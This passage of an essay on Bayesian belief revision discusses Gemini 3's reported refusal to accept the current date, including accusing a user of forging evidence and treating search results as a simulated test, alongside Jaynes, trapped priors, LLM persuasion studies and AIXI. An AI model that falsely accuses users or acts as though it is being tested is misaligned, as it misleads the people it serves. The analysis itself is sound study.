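In February 2026 another user published more excerpts. When this user asked who led the US Department of War, the model named the right person, but its reasoning treated the 2026 news stories from its own search as satire or an alternate reality. When asked about the US vice president hosting a talk show, it reasoned that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled invented scenarios. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it considered a wrong system clock, a request for predictions and a "future model with future data" as explanations. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable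 answer after spending a lot of time building a hypothetical world in which the answer made sense.

This evidence comes from anecdotes and published excerpts, not controlled studies. People tend to post their strangest exchanges, so we can't tell from the excerpts how often the model reasoned this way. But several users described the same pattern over three months, which a single odd conversation or Karpathy's stale system prompt probably can't fully explain.

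### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the same kind of disbelief in people and argued that it can be rational. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory*, he asked what credence to give to extrasensory perception (ESP). He thought zero was too dogmatic, for the reason behind Cromwell's rule. Following a suggestion by the statistician I. J. Good, he imagined how much evidence it would take to make him completely unsure whether ESP was real, and worked backwards to a prior of about one in ten billion.

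Jaynes then examined a real report in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of that chapter. It concerned experiments that Samuel Soal and a colleague published in 1954, in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. Each guess had a one in five chance of being right by luck. Over 37,100 guesses, luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410. That is only 25.36 per cent instead of 20, but it is 25.8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

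The likelihood ratio between a telepath who guesses right 25.36 per cent of the time and somebody relying on luck depends on the number of guesses *n*, the observed success rate *f* and the chance rate *p*:

ratio = exp( n × [ f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ] ).

These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 10^136. Even with a prior of one in ten billion, the posterior odds are about 10^126 to 1 in favour of telepathy. Jaynes observed that a researcher who believes in ESP would therefore find continued disbelief perversely unscientific.

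But the calculation considers only telepathy and luck, and readers of the report can think of other explanations. Mrs Stewart may have used a hidden mirror, the experimenters may have left out her bad days, or somebody may have made up the numbers. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including honest mistakes in the records. Let T be telepathy, C be chance, and D1, D2 and so on be the various deceptions. Bayes' theorem then gives

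P(T | data) = P(data | T) P(T) / [ P(data | T) P(T) + P(data | C) P(C) + Σ P(data | Di) P(Di) ],

where Σ means the sum over all the deceptions. Chance makes the data so improbable that its term is negligible. Suppose that each deception could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could. The likelihoods then cancel, leaving

P(T | data) ≈ P(T) / [ P(T) + Σ P(Di) ].

Once the card guesses have ruled out luck, they drop out of the formula and only the priors matter. If the agent began with a credence of one in a thousand in deception of some kind, the odds are now ten million to one that somebody is mistaken or lying. A higher score would not help Mrs Stewart. When a score is too high for luck to be plausible, the credence in luck moves to the other explanations, and nearly all of it goes to deception. Jaynes concluded that sensational data would persuade nobody of ESP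 until its advocates had lowered the reader's credence in deception below the credence in ESP.

His suspicion of Soal looks well founded. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes how sceptics spent decades examining Soal's experiments with another supposed telepath, Basil Shackleton. A participant had reported seeing Soal change ones into fours and fives on the record sheets. In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical traces of such changes in three of the forty sittings, and the changes accounted for all the apparent ESP in those sittings. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that somebody had inserted extra digits into the lists of targets, and that nearly all of these were hits. Even the Psi Encyclopedia of the Society for Psychical Research, which supports research on the paranormal, credits her with exposing likely manipulation. These findings make deception in the experiments with Mrs Stewart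 much more probable, though they don't prove that Soal altered her scores too.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to reject the truth. Jaynes recalled that educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore, until scientists studied fragments from a fall at Laigle in France in 1803. When he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of analysing signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude, other researchers did not believe them at first. Jaynes thought readers found it more likely that the two were charlatans than that any method could be that good, and that a claim of a 50 per cent improvement would have convinced everyone immediately. He and Bretthorst eventually won over doubters by giving them the computer programs to try on data of their own choosing.

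### Why more documents do not help

Karpathy's articles had the same effect on Gemini 3 as the 9,410 correct guesses had on Jaynes. Nobody measured the model's credences, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 1 in 10,000 that it is 2025, and 1 in 100 that it is 2024 and the user is forging evidence. It gives nearly all the rest to the possibility that it is 2024 and the user isn't forging anything. Documents dated 2025 practically rule out this last possibility, but you would expect them under both of the others.

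| Possibility | At the start | After one document or a thousand | After a genuine search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 2025 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.999 |
| It is 2024 and the user is forging evidence | 0.01 | 0.9901 | 0.001 |
| It is 2024 and the user is forging nothing | 0.9899 | about 0 | about 0 |

The first document makes the model a hundred times more confident that it is 2025, but it raises the probability of forgery by the same factor. Forgery started out a hundred times more probable than 2025, so the odds remain 100 to 1 in its favor. Each later document also has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two explanations, because a user willing to forge one would forge another, so even a thousand documents don't change the odds.

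Evidence from a single channel can shift the odds only so far. The articles were not independent observations, because they all depended on one man's honesty. If it is 2024, the model assigns about a 1 per cent chance to a forger who will supply as many convincing documents as it takes. The probability of seeing all the documents is therefore at least about 0.01 if it is 2024, and at most 1 if it is 2025. Together the documents can multiply the odds on 2025 by at most about 100, which isn't enough to convince an agent that starts at nearly 10,000 to 1 against.

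The model fetched the search results itself, and a user who can paste in a fake article can't easily make Google's search engine return one. Suppose such a result is 100,000 times less likely if the user is forging evidence than if it really is 2025. Odds of 100 to 1 for forgery then become 1,000 to 1 for 2025, which fits the sudden change Karpathy saw. The search tool let the model check the date for itself, as Jaynes's free programs had let his doubters check his results.

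In Karpathy's conversation, the documents may have made the model more confident of forgery, because it claimed to find signs of forgery in genuine pictures. If it treats each document as twice as likely under forgery, ten documents raise the odds of forgery from 100:1 to about 100,000:1. The same search result would then only bring the odds back to roughly even.

The most obvious mistake in this example is the prior, and a coherent response to the evidence can't make up for it. A model whose training text ends in 2024, and which its developer releases in November 2025, will never talk to the public in 2024, so it should expect the date to be later than anything it has read about. If it had started with a credence of 0.5 in the year being 2025 and 0.01 in forgery, the first article Karpathy showed it would have left it with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of 2025.

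### How trust in a source can keep out other evidence

*When learning becomes impossible* (Asher and Hunter, 2022) describes how trust in one source can shut out evidence from others. Its learner has no direct access to the facts and must rely on testimony. The learner starts with a credence of 0.6 in a background belief that makes the testimony 80 per cent credible, and 0.4 in another that makes it 20 per cent credible. Three favourable updates raise its credence in the first belief to about 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99. As the learner's trust grows, it finds the testimony more believable, which increases its trust further.

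Asher and Hunter note that this can happen even if the source only repeats itself. But that requires the learner to count each repetition as new evidence. A learner who recognised the repetition would stop at 0.86. Similarly, Gemini 3 should have learned nothing from the thousandth article.

Asher and Hunter also add an assumption that fits Gemini 3 rather well. A learner who thinks a trusted source covers a subject completely will treat anything missing from it as irrelevant or false. As the learner's trust grows, its credence in the missing facts falls towards zero, even if they are true. Gemini 3's main source about the world was its training text, which did not cover products released in late 2025. An agent that took this text to be complete would conclude that GPT-5 did not exist, as the model did in Blair's excerpts. This is only an analogy, because Asher and Hunter studied human readers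 of news and social media.

### When the search tool comes under suspicion

Karpathy's argument with the model ended once it used search, because it trusted the results. By February 2026, at least in the published excerpts, the model was treating search results as part of a test in its reasoning.

Suppose we add a fourth possibility, with a starting credence of 1 in 1,000, that it is 2024 and both the user and the search tool are part of a simulation. This is well below the 1 in 100 for an ordinary forger. The simulation hypothesis predicts both Karpathy's articles and the search results. After the articles, the odds of 2025, forgery and simulation are 1 to 100 to 10. The search result nearly rules out forgery but is not evidence against simulation, so the model ends up with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of simulation over 2025. Its credence in 2025 is only about 0.09, instead of 0.999.

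Further searches make no difference, for the same reason that further articles made none. However much evidence of this kind arrives, the odds between 2025 and a perfect simulation stay where they began. A starting credence of one in a million in the simulation would have been harmless, because 2025 would have ended up 100 times more probable. So the result depends on whether the agent begins by finding a convincing fake world more likely than the claim it is being asked to accept. (The distrust of the media in the example about Princess Diana protects a belief in the same way, but distrust of every source of information protects it from everything.)

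The agent can still correct its belief if it thinks the simulation might contain mistakes. Suppose it chooses its own questions, and each search has a 10 per cent chance of exposing an inconsistency if the results are fake. Each search that finds none multiplies the odds that it is in a simulation by 0.9, so about 22 such searches reduce odds of 10 to 1 to even. But the agent has to judge correctly what counts as a mistake. In the excerpts, the model's reasoning treated surprising news as a warning sign. Real news is often surprising, especially to an agent whose information is more than a year out of date, so an agent that reasons this way may grow more suspicious the more it reads.

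Blair guessed that Google had trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that it came to expect them everywhere. If so, the suspicion may have been correct during training, when most of its tasks were tests, and become wrong only when the public started using the model. Another user wondered whether the cause was training against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a text to take control of the model that reads it. Neither offered a test of these ideas.

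General overconfidence could also have contributed. On a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers of any model at the time. But when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time rather than declining, compared with 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A model that rarely admits ignorance might defend a wrong date without any theory about forgers. And once Gemini had accused Karpathy of lying, it may have kept defending the accusation simply because it had already made it. We can't separate these explanations using a single conversation, though the sudden reversal after the search suggests that trust in the source mattered.

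### Models that give way too easily

Controlled tests often find the opposite problem, that models abandon their answers too easily. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, tried to talk six language models out of their answers on general facts, medicine and social bias. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5 per cent of its answer changes after the first persuasive message. The researchers expected that asking models to state their confidence would make them more resistant, but the models gave way sooner.

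They also tried to train the models to resist. GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6 per cent robustness and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7 to 79.3 per cent, while the Llama models stayed below 14 per cent even after training on their own failures. So a model's stubbornness depends a great deal on which model it is and how its developers trained it.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models against forged evidence, which makes it a closer counterpart to Karpathy's conversation. GPT-4.1 wrote false claims based on real news articles, drafted supporting evidence, and then revised it to remove conflicts with well-known facts. Seven language models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief).

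Without the evidence, the models mostly rejected the false claims. With it, their belief scores rose by an average of 93 per cent. GPT-5's score rose from 1.94 to 3.91 for the subtlest claims, and from 1.19 to 2.86 even for blatant falsehoods. In 29 per cent of cases, the evidence also turned cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, into riskier advice, such as acting at once. The quality of the forgery mattered, since evidence from an earlier method slightly lowered GPT-5's score for the subtlest claims, to 1.72.

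The models may have been reasonable to believe the forged evidence, since human experts judged 89.5 per cent of it credible and the models had to rate each claim on the evidence in front of them. Jaynes's formula can produce either gullibility or stubbornness, depending on the priors. If an agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in a claim and 0.02 in somebody forging evidence for it, convincing evidence should leave the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of the claim. The agent resists only when it finds forgery more likely than the claim, as in the example of the year 2025.

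That makes either one harder to fix. Wan and colleagues reduced the effect of the forged evidence by having a second model look for signs of deceptive intent and warn the first. Such a warning could make matters worse for an agent that already suspects forgery everywhere. The agent needs a better estimate of which sources are honest, and making it more or less suspicious of all sources does not provide one.

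*AGM-Bench* examines what happens to a model's other beliefs after it accepts a new one. Its standard is the AGM theory of belief revision, a set of logical rules that treats beliefs as either held or not held, without credences. Suppose somebody believes that a parcel left on Monday and is travelling by train, and then learns that it left on Tuesday. They should accept the new day, drop the old one and keep their belief about the train. The benchmark tests seven models on 2,400 invented problems of controlled difficulty.

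All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they often changed more than necessary and dropped unrelated beliefs. When the information changed several times, they also kept using statements that had been withdrawn. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions.

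These results don't directly contradict what Karpathy saw. The theory's first rule requires the agent to accept whatever it learns, so a model can pass by taking in new facts without being able to judge whether to trust the person supplying them. Gemini 3 broke this rule as soon as it rejected the date, but Jaynes would also have broken it when he refused to believe that Mrs Stewart had ESP.

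## A fear of dogs that harmless encounters do not reduce

Gemini 3 could read Karpathy's news articles and disputed only where they came from. A severe fear of dogs may interfere earlier, by changing what the person sees, so that a dog running up to be stroked seems to lunge.

In *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2021) gave the name *trapped prior* to a belief that shapes how a person perceives new experience so strongly that contrary experience no longer weakens it. People perceive a mixture of what reaches their senses and what they expect. For example, many people who drink white wine dyed red say that it tastes like red wine. Someone who is sure that dogs are dangerous and sits in a room with a calm Rottweiler will perceive a mixture of the calm dog and the expected attack. If the expectation is strong enough, the mixture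 is terrifying, and the person remembers another terrifying dog. Alexander concluded that a million good experiences in a row could each make the fear worse. He thought that emotion made trapped priors more likely but wasn't necessary, so a program that assesses threats without feeling anything could also have them.

### Better safe than sorry

A month earlier, in *The precision of sensory evidence* (2021), Alexander had reviewed the theory he was building on. Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues proposed it in *Better safe than sorry* (2020) to explain why the same people are prone to worry, vague memories of their own lives, lasting fears and physical symptoms that doctors can't explain. They relied on *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Both the prediction and the input have a *precision*, which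 is 1 divided by the variance. The brain's conclusion falls between the two, closer to whichever is more precise. If you're waiting for a tall friend, you're more likely to mistake a tall stranger for him in the dark than in sunlight, because what you see in the dark is less precise.

Missing a real threat usually harms an animal far more than a false alarm does, so an animal that has often been in danger benefits from classifying things as threats quickly. Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that some people's brains do this by taking in little detail. Because the input is then imprecise, the expectation of danger dominates, and prediction errors do little to correct it.

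Van den Bergh and colleagues make a weaker claim than Alexander does. The experiments they cite train people to fear a harmless signal by pairing it with something unpleasant, and then present the signal alone. Anxious people's fear falls less steeply than other people's, or levels off higher. The researchers describe anxious people as needing to meet the signal without the unpleasant event more times before they treat it as safe. This means that they learn slowly, not that each harmless signal frightens them more.

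A person's behaviour may also fail to show that they are slowly learning, just as the walker's choice did not show how sure they were of the ice. Suppose being bitten is 100 times as bad as running from a dog. A person whose credence in a bite has fallen from 0.99 to 0.02 has learned a lot about dogs but still runs, because a 0.02 chance of a bite is twice as bad as running.

### Why averaging does not trap a belief

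If perception is a weighted average, we can write

perceived threat = w × expected threat + (1 − w) × actual threat,

where w is the weight on the expectation. Suppose a person expects a threat of 9 out of 10, the dog's real threat is 1, and w is 0.9. The person perceives a threat of 8.2, which is still frightening but less than they expected. If they expect 8.2 next time, they will perceive about 7.5. After ten such dogs the expectation is down to 3.8, and after twenty it is about 2. With w at 0.99 it takes 69 dogs to bring the expectation down to 5. It stays at 9 only if w is exactly 1, when experience has no weight at all.

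Averaging can slow learning a lot, but it can't make a harmless dog increase the fear, because an average of 9 and 1 is always below 9. Alexander wrote that under most reasonable ways of weighting the two, a friendly dog should make the fear slightly weaker, and that he didn't know why this doesn't happen in real life. He also doubted that any prior is trapped for good, and suspected that most would shift given more evidence than an ordinary person meets.

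Sometimes there may be no false belief to correct. Alexander describes patients who know that a dog won't hurt them but expect to panic near it. When they enter a room with the dog, they panic and are miserable, as they predicted, so they have good reason to expect the same next time.

### When the verdict becomes the evidence

Harmless dogs can strengthen the fear only if the person makes a further error. Suppose 99 of the 100 dogs a person has met were dangerous, so their credence that the next one will be dangerous is 0.99. The next dog sits calmly and wags its tail, which a harmless dog is five times as likely to do as a dangerous one. The odds that this dog is dangerous fall from 99:1 to about 20:1, a credence of 0.95. So far the person has made no error, since it is reasonable to use what they know about dogs when judging one of them.

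The person then revises their estimate of what proportion of dogs are dangerous. An exact Bayesian counts this dog as 95 per cent of a dangerous dog, which lowers the estimate from 99 per cent to 98.96 per cent. But a person who remembers the dog only as "dangerous" counts it as a whole dangerous dog, which raises the estimate to 99.01 per cent.

| Calm dogs met | Estimate if the person keeps the evidence | Estimate if the person keeps only the verdict |
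|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98.96% | 99.01% |
| 100 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 99.9% |

Both people met the same dogs and began with the same belief. The one in the right-hand column used the belief to interpret each dog, then used that interpretation as new evidence for the belief. Keeping the interpretation doesn't always do this much harm. In the weighted average, the person remembered a threat of 8.2 and the fear still fell. Here the person can only judge each dog "dangerous" or "harmless", and rounding to "dangerous" discards the slight evidence of harmlessness in each encounter.

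Strong evidence can still change the belief in the right-hand column. If a dog's behaviour were more than 99 times as likely from a harmless dog as from a dangerous one, the first such encounter would be remembered as one with a harmless dog, whereas even a thousand encounters with weaker evidence would not have that effect.

### How much misreading is too much

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, worked out how often an agent must misread evidence before its beliefs move away from the truth. Their agent chooses between two hypotheses, here "most dogs are dangerous" and "most dogs are harmless", and receives independent signals. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the agent currently favours, the agent misreads it as support with probability q. The agent doesn't know that it misreads signals, and it applies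 Bayes' rule correctly to what it thinks it saw.

Let θ be 0.6, and suppose that most dogs are harmless but the agent believes the opposite. Four encounters in ten will really look threatening. Of the six that don't, the agent misreads a share q. The probability that an encounter seems to confirm the false belief is therefore

0.4 + 0.6q,

which is above one half when q is above 1/6. From then on, the average encounter makes the agent more confident of something false. For any θ, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2θ).

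The agent may still give up its false belief if it happens to receive a run of contrary evidence and read it correctly. The table gives the probability that it never does, calculated from Rabin and Schrag's formulas with θ = 0.6.

| Share of contrary signals misread (q) | Agent starts undecided | Starts with a credence of 0.6 in the false belief | Starts with a credence of 0.992 in it |
|---|---|---|---|
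| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 16% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 32% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 72% | over 99% |

Below the threshold, the agent corrects its belief slowly. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.992 and misreads a tenth of the contrary signals needs about 150 signals on average to return to even odds, compared with 60 for an agent that misreads none. Above the threshold, the agent may never correct its belief, however much evidence it receives. This doesn't contradict the merging theorem, because an agent that misreads its data isn't conditionalising on what happened.

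A high prior and a tendency to misread are dangerous mainly when an agent has both. When q is 0.1, even the agent that starts out nearly certain recovers. When q is 0.25, that agent almost never does, though the undecided one usually reaches the truth.

Clearer evidence also makes permanent error less likely. If each signal is right nine times in ten (θ = 0.9), the agent has to misread more than 44 per cent of contrary signals before it drifts the wrong way. At that accuracy, an undecided agent that misreads half of contrary signals has a 2 per cent chance of ending up permanently wrong, compared with 34 per cent when θ is 0.6.

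The model keeps q the same however confident the agent is, which Rabin and Schrag admit is unrealistic. They also considered an agent that overlooks contrary signals instead of misreading them, and thought it would behave in much the same way. But it would have to overlook a larger share of them to keep a false belief, because a missed signal leaves the belief unchanged while a misread one strengthens it. With θ at 0.6, the threshold for q rises from 1/6 to 1/3. If anxious people mainly take in too little detail, as Van den Bergh and colleagues suppose, this second agent may describe them better.

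An agent in this model can't discover the problem by looking at its own record of the evidence. Suppose θ is 0.6 and the agent misreads half of the contrary signals. After 50 signals, there is a 27 per cent chance that someone who saw only the agent's tally, but knew about the misreading, would conclude that the agent favoured the wrong hypothesis. People who have only recently changed their minds, however, have probably seen more evidence for their new view than they realise, because they misread some of it before they switched.

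Rabin and Schrag illustrate the underlying mistake with a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher may reasonably take into account how well the student usually does, but is wrong to then treat the mark as further evidence of the student's ability. They also retell Karl Popper's story about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who confidently explained a case with his own theory without having seen the child. Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed Adler's experience was now thousand-and-one-fold.

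### Why an agent might throw the evidence away

Keeping only the interpretation of an ambiguous experience saves memory, though it looks foolish. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) modelled agents who receive both clear and ambiguous signals. The agents interpret each ambiguous signal in light of their current belief and then update on that interpretation, a process the researchers call "double updating".

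Two people who interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe can move further apart even when they see exactly the same things. Suppose that Anna has a credence of 0.6 that a neighbour's dog is dangerous and Ben has a credence of 0.4. They watch it do ten things, each as likely from a harmless dog as from a dangerous one. If they reasoned correctly, they would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. But suppose Anna records each one as a sign of danger, Ben records each one as a sign of friendliness, and both treat such signs as 1.5 times as likely under the hypothesis they favour. Anna then ends up at 0.99 and Ben at 0.01.

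In a 2015 draft, Fryer and colleagues found that updating in this way is optimal for an agent with limited memory that cares much more about the near future than the distant future. Such an agent has to decide what to do about the dog in front of it, so its best guess is the most useful thing to remember. The earliest version, *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (2013), adds that a very patient agent should instead interpret ambiguous signals partly at random, by a rule that changes over time, so that its early guesses don't determine everything that follows. So the policy that keeps a false belief in place may be sensible for an agent that can't store what it saw.

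### Counting the same evidence twice

A belief can also strengthen itself through related beliefs. The French psychiatrist Renaud Jardri and the neuroscientist Sophie Denève proposed in 2013 that something like this happens in schizophrenia, and called it *circular inference*. They described the brain as a network in which each belief sends support to related beliefs. For this to work, if belief A supports belief B, B must not send that same support back to A. Otherwise, the network counts A's own support as new evidence for A.

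Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that a dog is dangerous, and thinks its owner will be nervous with probability 0.8 if the dog is dangerous and 0.2 if it isn't. The person then hears a growl that is three times as likely from a dangerous dog as from a harmless one. The growl raises their credence that the dog is dangerous to 0.75. Their credence that the owner is nervous should then rise to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.65, although they haven't looked at the owner. After these two updates, an exact reasoner wouldn't change either credence again without new evidence.

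A circular reasoner notices that a nervous owner is a sign of a dangerous dog, and counts the credence of 0.65 as evidence for A. That multiplies the odds on A by

(0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35) / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.59 / 0.41, or about 1.44.

The odds on A rise from 3 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1, a credence of 0.81, and this raises the credence in B again. If each new message from B replaces the previous one, the odds on A settle at just under 5 to 1. But if the person counts every message as a new observation, the odds reach 22 to 1 after four rounds and nearly 1,800 to 1 after ten. All of this confidence comes from one growl, and looking at the owner might have removed much of it.

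Jardri, Denève and colleagues tested the idea in 2017. People with and without schizophrenia made a series of choices, with varying prior information and sensory evidence, and rated their confidence in each. Exact Bayesian reasoning fitted neither group, and a model with circular inference fitted both better. The patients tended to count the sensory evidence too many times, and those who did so most had more severe symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions. The results are some evidence that human reasoning contains loops. They support the trapped prior only indirectly, because these patients mostly overweighted the sensory evidence, while a frightened person who sees a friendly greeting as an attack overweights the prior.

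### Is this only bad arithmetic?

Several online commenters on Alexander's essay objected that an agent using Bayes' rule correctly can't have a trapped prior. However strong the prior, each friendly dog, or each report of a polar bear in California, should move the agent slightly towards the unlikely hypothesis, and these small changes add up. One critic said that the essay used "prior" for two different things, the expectation about this dog and the estimate of how many dogs are dangerous. The mistake is to let verdicts about particular dogs feed back into the general estimate. A person who keeps the two separate can also revise old verdicts, and after meeting enough friendly puppies may decide that some of the earlier dogs had been friendly too.

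The objection is correct about exact reasoning, as the first table in this section confirms. Its critics replied that nobody reasons exactly. A person can consider only a few hypotheses at a time, and may look for new ones only when the current ones do badly. If "dogs are safe" isn't among them, "this dog is hiding its aggression" can explain each friendly dog well enough that the person never looks for another explanation. Another commenter attributed the problem to forgetting. Someone who glimpses something white in the woods, and has no reason to think it matters, forgets it at once, so a hundred glimpses of a polar bear don't add up to evidence of one. Others suggested that the brain can't store the difference between 95 per cent and certainty.

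These replies explain how a belief could stop changing, but they explain less well why it would move in the wrong direction. That would also require the person to count the verdict as evidence. One commenter had a different doubt. After a long camping trip, this person found it easier to see things in new ways, which a fixed limit on memory or hypotheses wouldn't predict. The commenter suspected that some possibilities are too frightening to consider, which would make the resistance partly a matter of motive.

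### Do people really move the wrong way?

The best-known evidence comes from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper on 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Rabin and Schrag report that the students read studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, along with criticisms of those studies, and then rated how their views had changed. Supporters said they now favoured the death penalty more, and opponents said they favoured it less. Psychologists call this widening of the gap *polarisation*. Lord, Ross and Lepper attributed it to *biased assimilation*, in which people accept evidence that fits their view at face value but look hard for flaws in the rest. Scott Plous found a similar split in 1991, after people read about the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and a false military alert. Among those who favoured nuclear technology, 54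 per cent became more favourable and 7 per cent less so, while among those who opposed it, 45 per cent became more opposed and 7 per cent less so.

Neither result proves that the students' beliefs caused them to misread the evidence. Supporters and opponents may already have trusted different kinds of study, and E. T. Jaynes pointed out that two exact Bayesians who trust different sources can disagree more after seeing the same report. In 1983, John Darley and Paget Gross avoided this problem by creating the first impression themselves. They showed 70 students a video of a nine-year-old girl in either a rich or a poor neighbourhood. Students who judged her reading straight away put it at an average grade level of 4.29 if they had seen the rich neighbourhood and 3.90 if they had seen the poor one. Others first watched a second video, the same for everybody, in which she answered questions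 with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71, a gap more than twice as large.

Something similar can happen when people have no stake in the answer. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Everyone finished with the same image, but over half of those who began with a slightly blurred picture eventually recognised it, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred one. Their early guesses made the picture harder to recognise. This example is closer to Alexander's emotionless program than the death penalty example is, though the viewers may have ignored the later detail instead of misreading it.

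Later studies of political beliefs have had much less dramatic results. Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after, and by 1993 other psychologists were reporting mixed results. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three larger survey experiments, one on capital punishment. They randomly assigned people to see different evidence and found no sign that contrary evidence moved people's views in the opposite direction. People on both sides tended to move a little towards the evidence they saw.

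Fryer and colleagues also gave people summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty in an online experiment, and report results consistent with double updating. The difference in results may be partly due to the material. Their model predicts polarisation when the evidence is open to interpretation, and a study with one clear conclusion is less open to interpretation than several studies with mixed results. The experiments suggest that people often judge evidence by what they already believe, but seldom become more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it.

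### What exposure therapy changes

Treating people who fear dogs by bringing them close to dogs usually works, which it should not do if every harmless dog strengthened the fear. In this treatment, called *exposure therapy*, the patient faces the feared thing in a setting where nothing bad happens, often starting with something mild such as a photograph. In 2008 Kate Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues combined 33 randomised trials of treatments for specific phobias, and found that exposure did much better than no treatment and also did better than placebo treatments and other kinds of psychotherapy. In 1989 Lars-Göran Öst reported on 20 patients treated in a single session of up to three hours. About four years after treatment, 90 per cent of them were much improved or completely recovered, though he had no untreated group for comparison.

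The example of the 100 dogs suggests why a planned session might succeed where years of ordinary encounters had failed. A glimpse of one calm dog divides the odds that it is dangerous by 5, from 99 to 1 to about 20 to 1, so the person remembers another dangerous dog. If the person stays long enough to see three independent signs of harmlessness, each as strong as that glimpse, before judging the dog, the signs together divide the odds by 125, which brings them below even. The person then remembers a dog as harmless for the first time. Frightened people understandably leave early, which prevents this.

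Starting with a less frightening dog would have the same effect. If the person gives odds of only 2 to 1 that a caged puppy is dangerous, one sign that it is calm is enough for them to conclude that it is harmless, which then lowers the odds they give for the next dog. One of Alexander's readers did something like this with a rescue dog that was afraid of people. Luring the dog towards strangers with treats had made its fear worse. A trainer had the strangers ignore the dog and the owner reward it for moving away, and it eventually began to approach them on its own.

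Trials don't support Alexander's view that gradual steps are essential and that *flooding*, such as locking patients in with the Rottweiler, makes them more afraid. In 1971 Isaac Marks and colleagues gave 16 patients with phobias both flooding and a gentler treatment, in which they imagined the feared thing while relaxed. Flooding reduced their fear more. The sample was very small, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fear that grows whenever the experience is unpleasant. It fits the arithmetic better, because an intense session can also provide enough evidence to change the verdict if it lasts long enough.

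According to Van den Bergh and colleagues, a patient in exposure therapy mainly needs to pay close, open attention to the dog and stop preparing to flee, so that the details they notice can correct the belief. Therapists often tell patients instead that exposure works by showing them that the feared event won't happen. Van den Bergh and colleagues haven't tested their explanation against this one. They cite an analysis in which several types of therapy moderately reduced the general tendency to negative emotion, with little difference between the types, so attention to detail may not be the only thing that helps.

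## An ideal learner that never tests its belief

People who fear dogs mostly avoid them, so a therapist treating the fear has to arrange for the patient to meet one. Someone who crosses the road whenever a dog appears gets no evidence about whether it is dangerous, so better reasoning would not help. An agent can give every possibility some probability, follow Bayes' rule exactly and still keep a false belief for ever, if acting on the belief stops it from seeing any evidence against it. The clearest proof concerns an imaginary agent called AIXI.

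### What AIXI is

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It isn't given the rules that connect its actions to what it receives, so it considers every set of rules that a computer program could carry out, each called an *environment*. AIXI gives every environment a positive prior, higher for those that a shorter program can describe, and conditionalises on what it observes and receives. It takes all its future rewards into account but *discounts* them, counting distant rewards for less than near ones.

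A *policy* is a complete plan that specifies an action for every possible history. If w(ν) is the prior credence in environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that policy π would earn there, AIXI follows the policy with the largest value of

Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all the environments. No computer could carry out this calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal: another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none earns a higher expected reward across all of them, weighted by the prior. The weighting matters, because a strange prior makes strange behaviour optimal.

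AIXI obeys Cromwell's rule because it never gives a computable environment zero probability, and it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. But the merging theorem concerned agents that could not influence the data they observed. AIXI's actions partly determine what data it gets, so it may stay wrong about actions it never takes.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad this can get. Suppose an agent has two buttons. In the true environment, pressing the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, and pressing the right button always gives 0.8. A second environment gives the same rewards and observations until the agent first presses right. It then gives zero reward at that step and every later one, whatever the agent does. A program can carry out these rules too, so AIXI gives the second environment some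 credence from the start, and the choice of prior determines how much.

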